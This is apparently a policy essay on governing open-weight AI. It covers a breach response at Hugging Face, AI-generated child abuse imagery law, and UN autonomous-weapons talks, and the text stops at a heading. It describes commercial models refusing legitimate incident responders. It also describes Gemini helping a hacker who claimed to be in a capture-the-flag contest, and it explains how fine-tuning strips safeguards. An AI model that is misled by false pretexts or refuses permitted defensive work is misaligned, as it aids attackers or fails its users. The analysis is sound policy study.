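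Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI to work out which passwords and systems the intruder had reached, because the intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. Staff had to give the model real attack commands and malicious code to analyse. The commercial services blocked these requests because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face instead ran a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, on its own hardware, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

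Hugging Face did not know at that stage which model had attacked it. It considered both a jailbroken commercial model and an open-weight one without restrictions, and learned that the models were OpenAI's only when OpenAI came forward. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The attacking models therefore lacked restrictions that hindered the defenders.

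Uren cites the episode as a reason for the United States not to ban foreign open-weight models outright. It is good evidence that such models can be useful in an emergency, but not that defenders must always rely on them. Uren also mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI give selected security firms access to advanced hacking models. With similar access, Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals, but the credentials would still have left its own machines. Hugging Face said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own hardware before an attack.

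### Why the weights cannot enforce a rule about purpose

A language model calculates its answer from the text it receives. If an attacker and an investigator both paste in the same malicious script and ask what it does, the model is equally likely to refuse either of them, because nothing in the request distinguishes them. A developer who trains the model to refuse nine in ten such requests will therefore turn away 90% of both groups.

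Users can lie about why they are asking. Google caught a hacker with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that had already been broken into. Gemini declined, but helped after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which security enthusiasts practise on systems set up for the purpose. Google said the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

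A company that runs a model can use information from outside a request, such as where the customer works or how the request compares with thousands of others. LAMEHUG's requests for commands to describe a computer and copy its documents could have come from an office technician making backups, so even a cautious model would have had little reason to refuse them. But identical requests were probably arriving from many unrelated computers, which was suspicious. The Qwen model could not detect that pattern because it answered each request separately, but Hugging Face might have noticed it.

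A developer could try to build an identity check into the weights by training the model to discuss attacks only when the request includes a secret code. But any approved user could leak the code, and anyone with the weights could remove the check by fine-tuning. Refusals work better for requests that have few honest uses, though fine-tuning can remove those too. Leaving material about hacking out of the training data would be harder to undo, but it would limit both attackers and defenders, and Hugging Face would have had a weaker model to use in July.

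## AI-generated child abuse imagery and a prohibition most states share

A ban on using AI to make sexual images of children should work better across borders than a ban on military use or hacking. A hacking command can serve an attacker or a defender, but almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make these images. Distributing photographs of child sexual abuse is a crime in nearly every country, and police forces have worked together against it for decades. The people behind LAMEHUG were probably safe in Russia because the government there had no wish to arrest them, but few governments want to shelter people who trade in abuse imagery.

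AI models can turn a photograph of a real child into abuse imagery or produce a realistic abuse image of a child who does not exist. Countries largely agree that the altered photographs are illegal, but they still differ on wholly synthetic images, and this disagreement has hindered police.

### The shared law and its gaps

The main treaty is the Convention on Cybercrime, which gave Ukraine a way to seek Hugging Face's records. It is usually called the Budapest Convention, after the city where countries first signed it in 2001, and countries outside Europe can join. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* lists two more since then, Seychelles and Kazakhstan. Article 9 requires parties to criminalise abuse imagery, and other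 articles require them to help each other with evidence and extradition.

Article 9 of the Budapest Convention covered realistic images of minors long before any AI model could generate them. In June 2026, the committee that oversees the convention met its counterpart for the Lanzarote Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on child sexual abuse. The Council of Europe's *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation* (2026) records their shared view that both treaties apply whatever technology produced an image, even if the child does not exist. Police can therefore already use the Budapest Convention to request evidence in cases involving AI-generated images.

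However, Article 9 lets members opt out of the part on realistic images, and some have. The Dutch Treaty Database lists reservations by Andorra and Argentina, among others. The United Kingdom opted out in 2011 because Scotland had no offence covering realistic images not derived from a photograph of a real person. These opt-outs matter because countries generally extradite people only for conduct that both treat as a crime. The two committees asked members to reconsider their reservations but cannot force them to.

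The United States accepted this part of Article 9 only as far as its Constitution allows. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appear to show minors, partly because nobody abuses a child to make them. Prosecutors can still charge people who distribute synthetic images that meet the legal test for obscenity. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the court had protected the private possession of obscene material at home. American prosecutors would therefore find it hardest to convict someone who makes wholly synthetic images on a home computer and shows them to nobody. An open-weight model lets that person make the images without relying on a company to host the model.

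A second treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, could eventually reach further, because China and Russia have signed it and neither belongs to the Budapest Convention. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. As of 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed but only three had ratified, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The number of signatures was 79 in July. The United States has not signed. Countries that have signed but not ratified do not yet have to carry out the treaty.

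Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam are the three countries that have ratified the treaty. Qatar excluded the articles on child abuse imagery, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, Qatar said these articles contradicted sharia, its legislation and its social values. Qatar has therefore accepted no duty under this treaty to criminalise child abuse imagery, but this does not mean it permits the material, and its duties under other treaties are unaffected.

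The UN treaty is also less demanding on synthetic images than the Budapest Convention. Article 14, as printed in the Council of the EU's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), covers both real and simulated sexual activity, but a country can limit the offence to material that represents "an existing person" without entering a reservation. A country could therefore ratify and fully comply with the treaty while still allowing sexual images of children who do not exist.

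### Operation Cumberland

Operation Cumberland, one of the first police operations against wholly synthetic abuse imagery, had to deal with these differences. Danish police led it with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. They had already arrested the main suspect, a Dane, when forces in several countries made most of the other arrests simultaneously on 26 February 2025. Albanian Daily News' *25 Arrested in Global Hit Against AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that the 19 participating countries had by then identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 and searched 33 homes. Europol expected further arrests.

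According to the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*, the agency also said that a lack of national legislation had made the case "exceptionally challenging for investigators". Police in a country where an image is not criminal may have no legal basis for a search, even when a foreign force gives them the suspect's name and address. This may partly explain why officers had arrested only about one suspect in eleven, although the operation was still at an early stage. Riehle (2025), in *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, adds that realistic synthetic images make it harder for investigators to tell which pictures show a real child who needs help.

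As part of the operation, police in Republika Srpska, part of Bosnia and Herzegovina, searched places linked to a man who had used a platform for AI-generated abuse imagery. The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* reports that the platform took subscriptions through PayPal and that police were preparing a criminal report for "Exploitation of Children for Pornography". That offence does not depend on whether AI was used, so the police did not need to know which model had made the images or whether its weights were public.

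The suspects were exposed because they belonged to a group that shared images through a website. A person who makes images alone pays nobody and leaves no record with a platform, so an investigation like Cumberland would be unlikely to find that person. Police may still come across the images while investigating something else, and in Britain border officers may also find them. *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a new power for these officers to make travellers unlock their devices if they reasonably suspect the traveller is carrying abuse imagery.

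### What the yearly figures count

The most widely quoted figures on this material come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to remove it. The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). A month later, the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) reported a far steeper rise.

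The number of individual images and videos rose by 14%, while the number of reports rose by 154%, from 193 to 491. One report can be a web address with a single picture or with hundreds. If both counts cover the same material, the average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The imagery therefore turned up in many more places, while the total amount that analysts found grew modestly. Neither figure counts offenders or victims. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of pictures of the same child, so one prolific person can noticeably raise the number of images.

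AI material is still a small share of what the charity handles. The IWF's *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 reports confirmed to contain or lead to abuse imagery, so the 491 AI reports are about one in 630. The true share is probably higher, because analysts find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic pictures from photographs (Desmarais, 2026, *Infinite violations*). The AI material is also more extreme on average. Of the 3,443 AI videos, 65% fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of other videos (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*).

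The figures have two larger gaps for a government deciding whether to restrict open-weight models. They do not identify the model used to make each image, so they cannot show how much of the material came from open-weight models. They also leave out images that people make but do not share, so a fall in next year's count could mean that fewer people were making the images or that more of them had stopped sharing.

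### Hosts, payment companies and the remaining copies

Hosts and payment companies have strong reasons to help stop this material. A host that knowingly keeps abuse imagery online risks prosecution in most countries where it does business, and a payment company can close a seller's account without waiting for a trial. Companies that store pictures can also check uploads against the IWF's list of hashes, short codes that identify known images. The charity added 317,101 new images and videos to the list in 2025. The list works well against old images that people repost, but a newly generated picture won't match anything on it until someone has found and assessed it.

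It is hard to judge how much these companies have achieved against AI material. Europol's published results for Cumberland cover suspects, arrests, searches and seizures, but not how many files hosts removed, how many accounts PayPal closed or whether the platform's customers went elsewhere. In 2025 the IWF found AI imagery in new places, including AI companion sites and adverts on mainstream social media. This could mean that sellers were moving in response to removals, or equally that the market was growing.

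The operation is nevertheless good evidence that police can reach users abroad when the governments involved agree that a crime has occurred. But shutting down a platform only ends its sales, and a former customer with suitable model weights can keep making images at home. British and EU lawmakers have responded by writing rules for the models and systems as well as the images.

### Britain's offence for adapted models

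The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator". The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In late August, the government's legislation website still listed these sections as not in force.

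The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines a "thing" to include a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a file of weights. Suppose a man in Leeds fine-tunes a general image model to produce abuse imagery and uploads the result to an American host. Once the sections are in force, he commits the offence separately by adapting, possessing and supplying the model. A woman in Cardiff who knowingly downloads his version commits the possession offence even before she makes any images. If the man does the same in Spain, British courts can still try him, because the offence covers UK nationals and companies abroad.

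The host does not commit the offence if it didn't know what the file was when the man uploaded it and removes it promptly once it finds out. Like the American copyright rules that led GitHub to take down copies of Meta's model, this rule gives hosts a reason to act on complaints without requiring them to search everything they store.

This approach makes detection somewhat easier because police who seize a computer may find an adapted model even if its owner has deleted every image. Investigators may have to run the model to prove what someone built it to do, which would ordinarily risk breaking the law. The Act provides a defence for people who run such a model to prevent or investigate crime.

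The offence is much less useful against the developer of the original model, who made a general image generator that somebody else adapted. The words "for use for" suggest that a prosecutor must show more than that the model can produce illegal images. A looser wording could have criminalised ordinary artists who use the same model. But the narrower wording also means that a company that publishes a model without any safeguards probably commits no offence, provided it did not build the model for abuse.

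Most other countries have no treaty duty to pass a similar law. The offence of making or distributing criminal tools in Article 11 of the UN convention covers only tools for hacking and related interference with computers and data. Once in force, the convention could still help British police obtain evidence, because it provides for sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country asked for evidence might refuse if its own law allowed people to possess the model.

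UN members will meet in January to consider negotiating a protocol to the treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that covers the criminal use of AI alongside extremism and offences involving historical content. Under a Chinese proposal, payment and technical support companies could be liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone creates new offences. That caution is reasonable for abuse images themselves, since the existing offences already apply to AI. But there is a gap for models adapted to make such images, and a short amendment to Article 11 would close it more safely than a broad new crime of misusing AI.

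### The EU's ban on systems and its new criminal law

The EU has added two prohibitions to the AI Act, its general law on AI. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, including "nudifier" apps that undress people in photographs. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the bans have applied since 2 December, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package*. It is too early to know how regulators will enforce them.

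The bans cover selling or supplying such systems as well as using them, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they apply both to systems designed to make the prohibited material and to systems for which such output is reasonably foreseeable. The second category goes further than the British offence. A company that offers a general image generator without serious precautions could therefore be in breach even if it never intended anyone to misuse it.

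Almost any developer who releases open weights can foresee that someone will try to remove the safeguards. If that were enough for a breach, the ban could cover nearly every capable open-weight image generator, far more than most of its supporters described. If regulators consider only the published version, a company could comply by adding safeguards that users can easily remove. Under a sensible reading, compliance would probably depend on what precautions the developer took and how well they survive modification, but the courts have yet to consider this reading.

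The digital rights group EDRi objects that legislators rushed the bans through the wrong procedure. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) also points out that companies can still export systems that are illegal to supply within the EU. This is a serious weakness, because a European company could sell a prohibited system abroad and its customers could send the images back into the EU.

The AI Act relies mainly on fines for companies and other organisations, and its duties for users exclude purely personal activity. A separate directive on child sexual abuse is meant to cover individuals. Negotiators agreed on its contents on 22 June 2026, and WeProtect Global Alliance, a coalition against online child abuse, expected at the time that it would be adopted in the autumn. The directive would require every member state to criminalise designing, adapting, distributing or supplying AI systems for making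 abuse material, according to a June statement from the IWF. ECPAT's *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead* adds that the definition of abuse material covers AI-generated images made for personal use. Once national parliaments have put these rules into their own law, future operations like Cumberland should not face the same legal gaps, at least inside the EU.

### Permission to test a model

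Developers who want to prevent this use can't simply prompt a model to see whether it produces abuse imagery, because creating and possessing the images is illegal even for a tester. A careful company may therefore know less about this risk than about its model's ability to write malicious code.

Britain has decided to make an exception to the prohibition for testing. Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools* describes a plan under which the government would permit selected AI companies and child safety organisations to examine models and check that they have safeguards against producing child abuse images. As described, the plan permits testing but does not require it, so a developer could still publish a model's weights without having it tested.

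Checking the safeguards is reasonable for a closed model, but testers of an open-weight model would also need to examine it with the safeguards removed. If the result is bad, the developer can still withhold the weights or retrain the model.

Testers could also examine models that are already public, and hosts could delete any that fail. But people who had downloaded a general image model before the test would still have a working copy. The British offence would probably not cover keeping it, because nobody made or adapted the model for abuse.

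## United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have worked together against child abuse imagery partly because few of them want to protect its makers. Agreement on autonomous weapons is harder because the governments writing the rules include those most likely to use the weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a set of rules for them. In November the treaty's members decided to keep working on an "instrument" until 2028, without promising that it would be binding.

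These rules apply to states and their weapons. They cover a general-purpose model only when someone builds it into a weapon, and the duties then fall on the state that uses the weapon, not on the model's developer.

### What the expert group had to produce

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts began meeting in 2017. Governments' proposals ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they gave the group a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments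 could work on the same text whether or not they wanted a ban. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" when he opened the last session on 31 August 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

### The September text

The group adopted its report on 4 September. Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon as any combination of "one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

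Some delegations had wanted the definition to depend on what a system was built for, but the group rejected this. On the last day, In den Bosch explained that the definition "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed", according to an automatic United Nations transcript, but depends on what the system can do.

Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under that wording the station was clearly not part of the weapon. Sari argues that under the looser phrase "operating together", a sensor or an analysis program might count as a component simply because it could feed into an attack. Even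 on this reading, the combination must include a weapon, and publishing an object-recognition model does not create one. ChatBIT, the Chinese military researchers' question-answering tool, would also fall outside the definition unless somebody connected it to a weapon.

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is a complete draft of rules on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) from December 2025, though the GGE later changed much of its wording. It prohibits using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", using them against civilians, and using any that nobody could use lawfully. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already forbids all three for any weapon.

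The more original part of the draft concerned "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit which types of target a weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. They should make sure that it cannot significantly change its own mission, including through machine learning during the operation, and that someone can switch it off in time. They should also test weapons realistically, train operators and review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets.

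Several provisions were dropped from the text. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regrets that the July draft no longer restricted attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects can stop being military targets when their use changes, as when a bus carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

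Governments made further cuts on the final day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the text in private. They removed a reference to ethical considerations, the requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and a provision for humans to review military targets selected by AI. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions.

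The most important deletion for technology that spreads easily came a day earlier, on 3 September. The December draft said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and In den Bosch removed the equivalent paragraph. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records his reasons. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, and "should" might have weakened duties that already exist. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to address the transfer of such systems and the risk of their diversion to others. The deleted paragraph was about finished weapons, and it would not have stopped anyone from putting an object-recognition model online.

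Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has. The group recommended that members endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", according to the chair's presentation in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations that would produce a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW that binds only the members that separately accept it. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower proposal by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, with fifteen days of negotiation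 in each of 2027 and 2028. Support looked broad, as more than 70 states had backed the group's draft as a basis for negotiations and 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

Russia alone could still block any decision, because the CCW decides by consensus. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion.

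*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of the mandate changed on the last night of the talks. Løvold works with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the account is critical of both governments. At around two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and it no longer mentioned prohibitions.

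ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members set 2028 as the date for this work. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The instrument could still become a binding protocol if every member agrees. Until then, the September text is a list of provisions that governments were willing to write down together, and the only binding rules are those of existing humanitarian law.

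### Open software in drones

Armed drones already run on free software. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at airfields deep inside Russia with 117 small drones smuggled in on trucks. The technology site 404 Media reported that the drones ran ArduPilot, an autopilot that hobbyists began writing in 2007 and that anyone can download. The developers' code of conduct forbids knowingly helping to weaponise it, but the licence does not restrict its use. The following month Auterion, whose founder created another open-source autopilot, PX4, announced a Pentagon contract to send 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine. The kits let a drone keep following a target after jamming cuts it off from its pilot.

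An autopilot keeps a drone level and on course but does not recognise objects, so these cases are better evidence of how armies use open software than of how they use open-weight models. There is less evidence about models because armies do not announce which ones their drones carry. Reuters found a 2025 patent filing in which researchers at Beihang University in Beijing used DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets by itself. It ran on ordinary commercial equipment, a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia module. Capable object-recognition models for such hardware are free to download, though that does not prove the Russians used one.

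The best-known family of these models is YOLO ("you only look once"). Its creator, Joseph Redmon, gave up computer vision research in 2020, partly because of its military uses. A small recent version has about three million weights and fits in a file of a few megabytes, while Kimi K3 has nearly a million times as many weights. Controls on data-centre chips or cloud computing are therefore irrelevant to models this small, though they might hinder a group that wants to run the largest language models.

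### One model, from download to attack

Suppose a company in state A publishes a model that finds people, cars and boats in photographs. An army in state B downloads it, fine-tunes it on several thousand aerial pictures of armoured vehicles, and installs it in a drone that carries an explosive charge.

At first the pilot picks out a tank on a video screen and the model only keeps the drone pointed at it. Because a person has chosen the target, the drone appears to fall outside paragraph 25. The drone becomes an autonomous weapon when the army adds a search mode, in which it flies over an area and attacks any armoured vehicle it recognises. In den Bosch explained that a system is not excluded just because people chose the class of target, if the system decides which members of that class to hit. The definition depends on capability, so the drone still meets it when the pilot leaves the search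 mode off. The army may have added only a short piece of code, leaving the airframe, the camera and possibly even the weights unchanged.

Whether the army may lawfully use the search mode depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose the model recognises 95% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for armour. Over a stretch of front line with 20 armoured vehicles and 10 civilian ones, it would pick out 19 armoured vehicles and probably no civilian ones. Over a busy road with 5 armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it would pick out about 5 armoured vehicles and 10 civilian ones. Two in three of its targets would be civilian, and an attack there would very likely be illegal. The December draft's limit on the area and duration of an attack was more useful than it looks, because it could separate these two cases. A rule about the weights could not, since the weights are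 the same in both.

The company's published model also recognises people, so the army could use it to target them without any fine-tuning. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a serious risk of illegal attacks, since it would have to spare soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. A general-purpose model that learned to find people in pictures has not been trained to recognise surrender.

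### Weapons reviews

A legal review is supposed to catch such problems before the drone flies. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". In the example, B must carry out this review. The company in A has no such duty, and A's government has one only if its own forces adopt the weapon.

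Sari thinks the September definition could widen these reviews. If anything that can feed into an attack is a component of the weapon, an army might have to review software that is not itself a weapon. That would burden armies, but it would be sensible in this case because almost all the legal risks of B's drone come from the model. Open weights also make a review somewhat easier. The army can test the exact file it will use as often as it likes and then keep that version, whereas the provider of a closed model may change it without notice.

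Article 36 reviews have serious limits. About 175 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. States examine their own weapons and need not publish the results, so outsiders seldom know whether a review took place. The procedure is also better suited to a missile that takes ten years to develop than to a model that a front-line workshop retrains every two weeks. An army could adapt it by testing every new version of a model on a fixed set of pictures that includes many ambulances, tractors and buses. Lawyers would then need to decide only which error rates are acceptable in which places. Article 36 allows this, but foreign governments cannot check whether any army does it.

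### Who answers for an unlawful strike

If the drone hits a bus, B is responsible. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, including soldiers who exceed their orders, and owes reparation for the harm when that conduct breaks international law. B cannot blame the model. The December draft states that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The victims' government does not need to find out whose weights were on board to hold B responsible.

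State A is in a very different position because governments are not generally responsible for what private companies do, unless the company acted on the government's instructions or under its control. A state can also share responsibility for helping another state break the law, but only if it knows the circumstances. Letting a company publish a model worldwide falls far short of that. The argument that A shares responsibility would be much stronger if A sent engineers to tune the model for B's search drones after credible reports that the drones were hitting buses.

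Enforcement against states is difficult because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and governments at war rarely have. Prosecutors can charge individuals instead, but under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. A commander who sent the drone over the busy road could say that the intended targets were tanks. A binding rule on area and duration would help, because a court could decide whether the commander had set the limits, which is simpler than proving intent. Countries would first have to make breaking that rule a crime.

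### Armed groups

Rebels can download the same model, and humanitarian law binds them even though they cannot join the CCW or Additional Protocol I and Article 36 does not apply to them. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions binds "each Party to the conflict" in a civil war, including organised armed groups. Customary law (rules that come from the settled practice of states) also requires these groups to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The CCW has applied to civil wars since its members amended it in 2001, and the amendment covers every party to the fighting in a state that has accepted it. A future protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore legally bind rebels.

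When a drug gang attacks a rival outside any armed conflict, only ordinary criminal law applies, not humanitarian law. The same goes for a lone attacker. The ICRC lists criminal and terrorist use among its reasons for wanting a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since such weapons may end up with groups their makers never intended to supply.

If an armed group uses the drone, the group's home state is not automatically responsible. The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in a case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, that a state is responsible for a group's violations only if it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. Providing money, training and weapons did not amount to such control, though the United States was still responsible for its own part in helping the rebels. A government that does nothing while a group on its territory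 downloads and adapts a model is even further from meeting that standard. The December draft would have required states to "take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations" by people under their jurisdiction, but only violations of international law that involve autonomous weapons.

### Making states control private conduct

The rules on biological weapons require more of governments. Under Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, each member must "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of these weapons on its territory. The government must abstain and also stop companies, laboratories and individuals from doing these things.

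In 2004, UN Security Council resolution 1540 extended a similar duty to nuclear and chemical weapons, and to every UN member. The Council adopted it under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members, so it applies to states whether or not they sign a treaty. Governments must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against private people who make, acquire or use such weapons. They must also account for and guard the materials, and police their borders and exports. The resolution's definition of a means of delivery includes unmanned systems specially designed to carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, so it already covers drones of that kind.

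An AI version could easily copy the first of these duties. Each country would make it a crime for private groups to build or use an autonomous weapon, much as Britain has done with AI models adapted to produce abuse imagery. That would remove safe havens on paper and give states a common offence for extradition.

The duty to guard materials is much harder to apply to model weights. A nuclear bomb needs many kilograms of highly enriched uranium or several of plutonium, and few countries can produce either. Inspectors weigh the stock, so they can tell if some is missing. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, and an inspector could count the copies on a server every day without learning how many exist elsewhere.

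Biology is a closer comparison, because a microbe also copies itself, and the record there is mixed. Japan had joined the Biological Weapons Convention and passed a law to implement it by 1982, but the religious group Aum Shinrikyo grew anthrax and sprayed it from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993. Nobody fell ill, largely because the group had obtained a harmless vaccine strain. The difficulty of getting a dangerous strain protected the neighbours when the law did not. Somebody who wants an object-recognition model faces no similar difficulty, because the best versions are on the same websites as the rest.

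A state could instead guard the explosives and detonators that an armed drone needs, which most countries already control. Restricting these is probably a better way to stop a terrorist than restricting the software. The weights of a very large model can also be guarded before the developer publishes them, while they are on a limited number of machines and are very expensive to reproduce. A duty to secure them at that stage would closely resemble the duty to secure nuclear material, but it would do little about small models, which a competent student can train from public images.

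Getting the Security Council to agree would be no easier than carrying out the inspections. A decision needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which include the two governments that weakened the text in Geneva.

### Whether an uncontrollable technology is worth a ban

The best precedent for a ban is in the CCW itself. In 1995 its members prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had made them a standard weapon by then, and none has since. The ban did not cover other lasers, which armies still use to measure distances and guide bombs, and which remain common in shops and hospitals. Soldiers could misuse a rangefinder to blind someone, but a government that wants a purpose-built weapon has to order it, test it and train people to use it, and would have difficulty justifying that order to its own lawyers.

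Bans can also affect countries that reject them. The United States never joined the 2008 treaty against cluster bombs, yet Textron, the last American company making them, stopped in 2016. It blamed the political climate, which had made it hard to get foreign sales approved. A manufacturer that advertises drones for hunting people could face similar pressure, particularly if it wants European customers. But stigma can weaken when a country feels threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the anti-personnel mine ban treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because of the threat from Russia.

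Critics have a stronger argument that compliance would be hard to verify. A drone that hits a tank leaves much the same wreckage whether a pilot or a model chose the target. An army can show visitors a drone without the search mode and install the mode afterwards, and a file of a few megabytes is far easier to hide than a blinding laser. A captured drone's memory may be encrypted or erased. The July draft required the weapons' workings to be traceable, so that someone could reconstruct why a system had attacked. A good log would settle many disputes, but the army that owns the drone also owns the log. Under the December draft, states would have investigated incidents through their own "internal mechanisms", with no outside inspector.

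This objection shows that a ban could not stop anyone from acquiring the capability. It is a weaker argument against a rule on where and how armies use the weapons, because strikes on buses and markets leave victims and witnesses. A government could more easily get away with one hidden search mode than with a thousand drones that keep hitting civilian vehicles under heavy jamming.

Governments also worry that measures on autonomous weapons could hold back civilian technology. One of the guiding principles that CCW members adopted in 2019 is that their measures "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies". On the last day of the September talks, Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data.

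These governments have little to fear from the September text, because its duties concern weapons and fall on the armies that use them. They would have much more to worry about if states tried to control the software itself, as resolution 1540 controls uranium. The model in B's drone can also be used to count cattle, find lost hikers and stop a car before it hits a cyclist. A government that restricted downloads would restrict all of these uses, while the army in B could keep using the copy it already has.

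## The EU AI Act and duties on those who release a model

The rules discussed in Geneva would apply to armies but not to the developers of general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and also places duties on companies that release general-purpose models, with much heavier duties for the most powerful ones. The bans apply to what the Act calls systems, which are products built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The release duties apply to the models themselves, which are essentially the weights.

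### The prohibited practices

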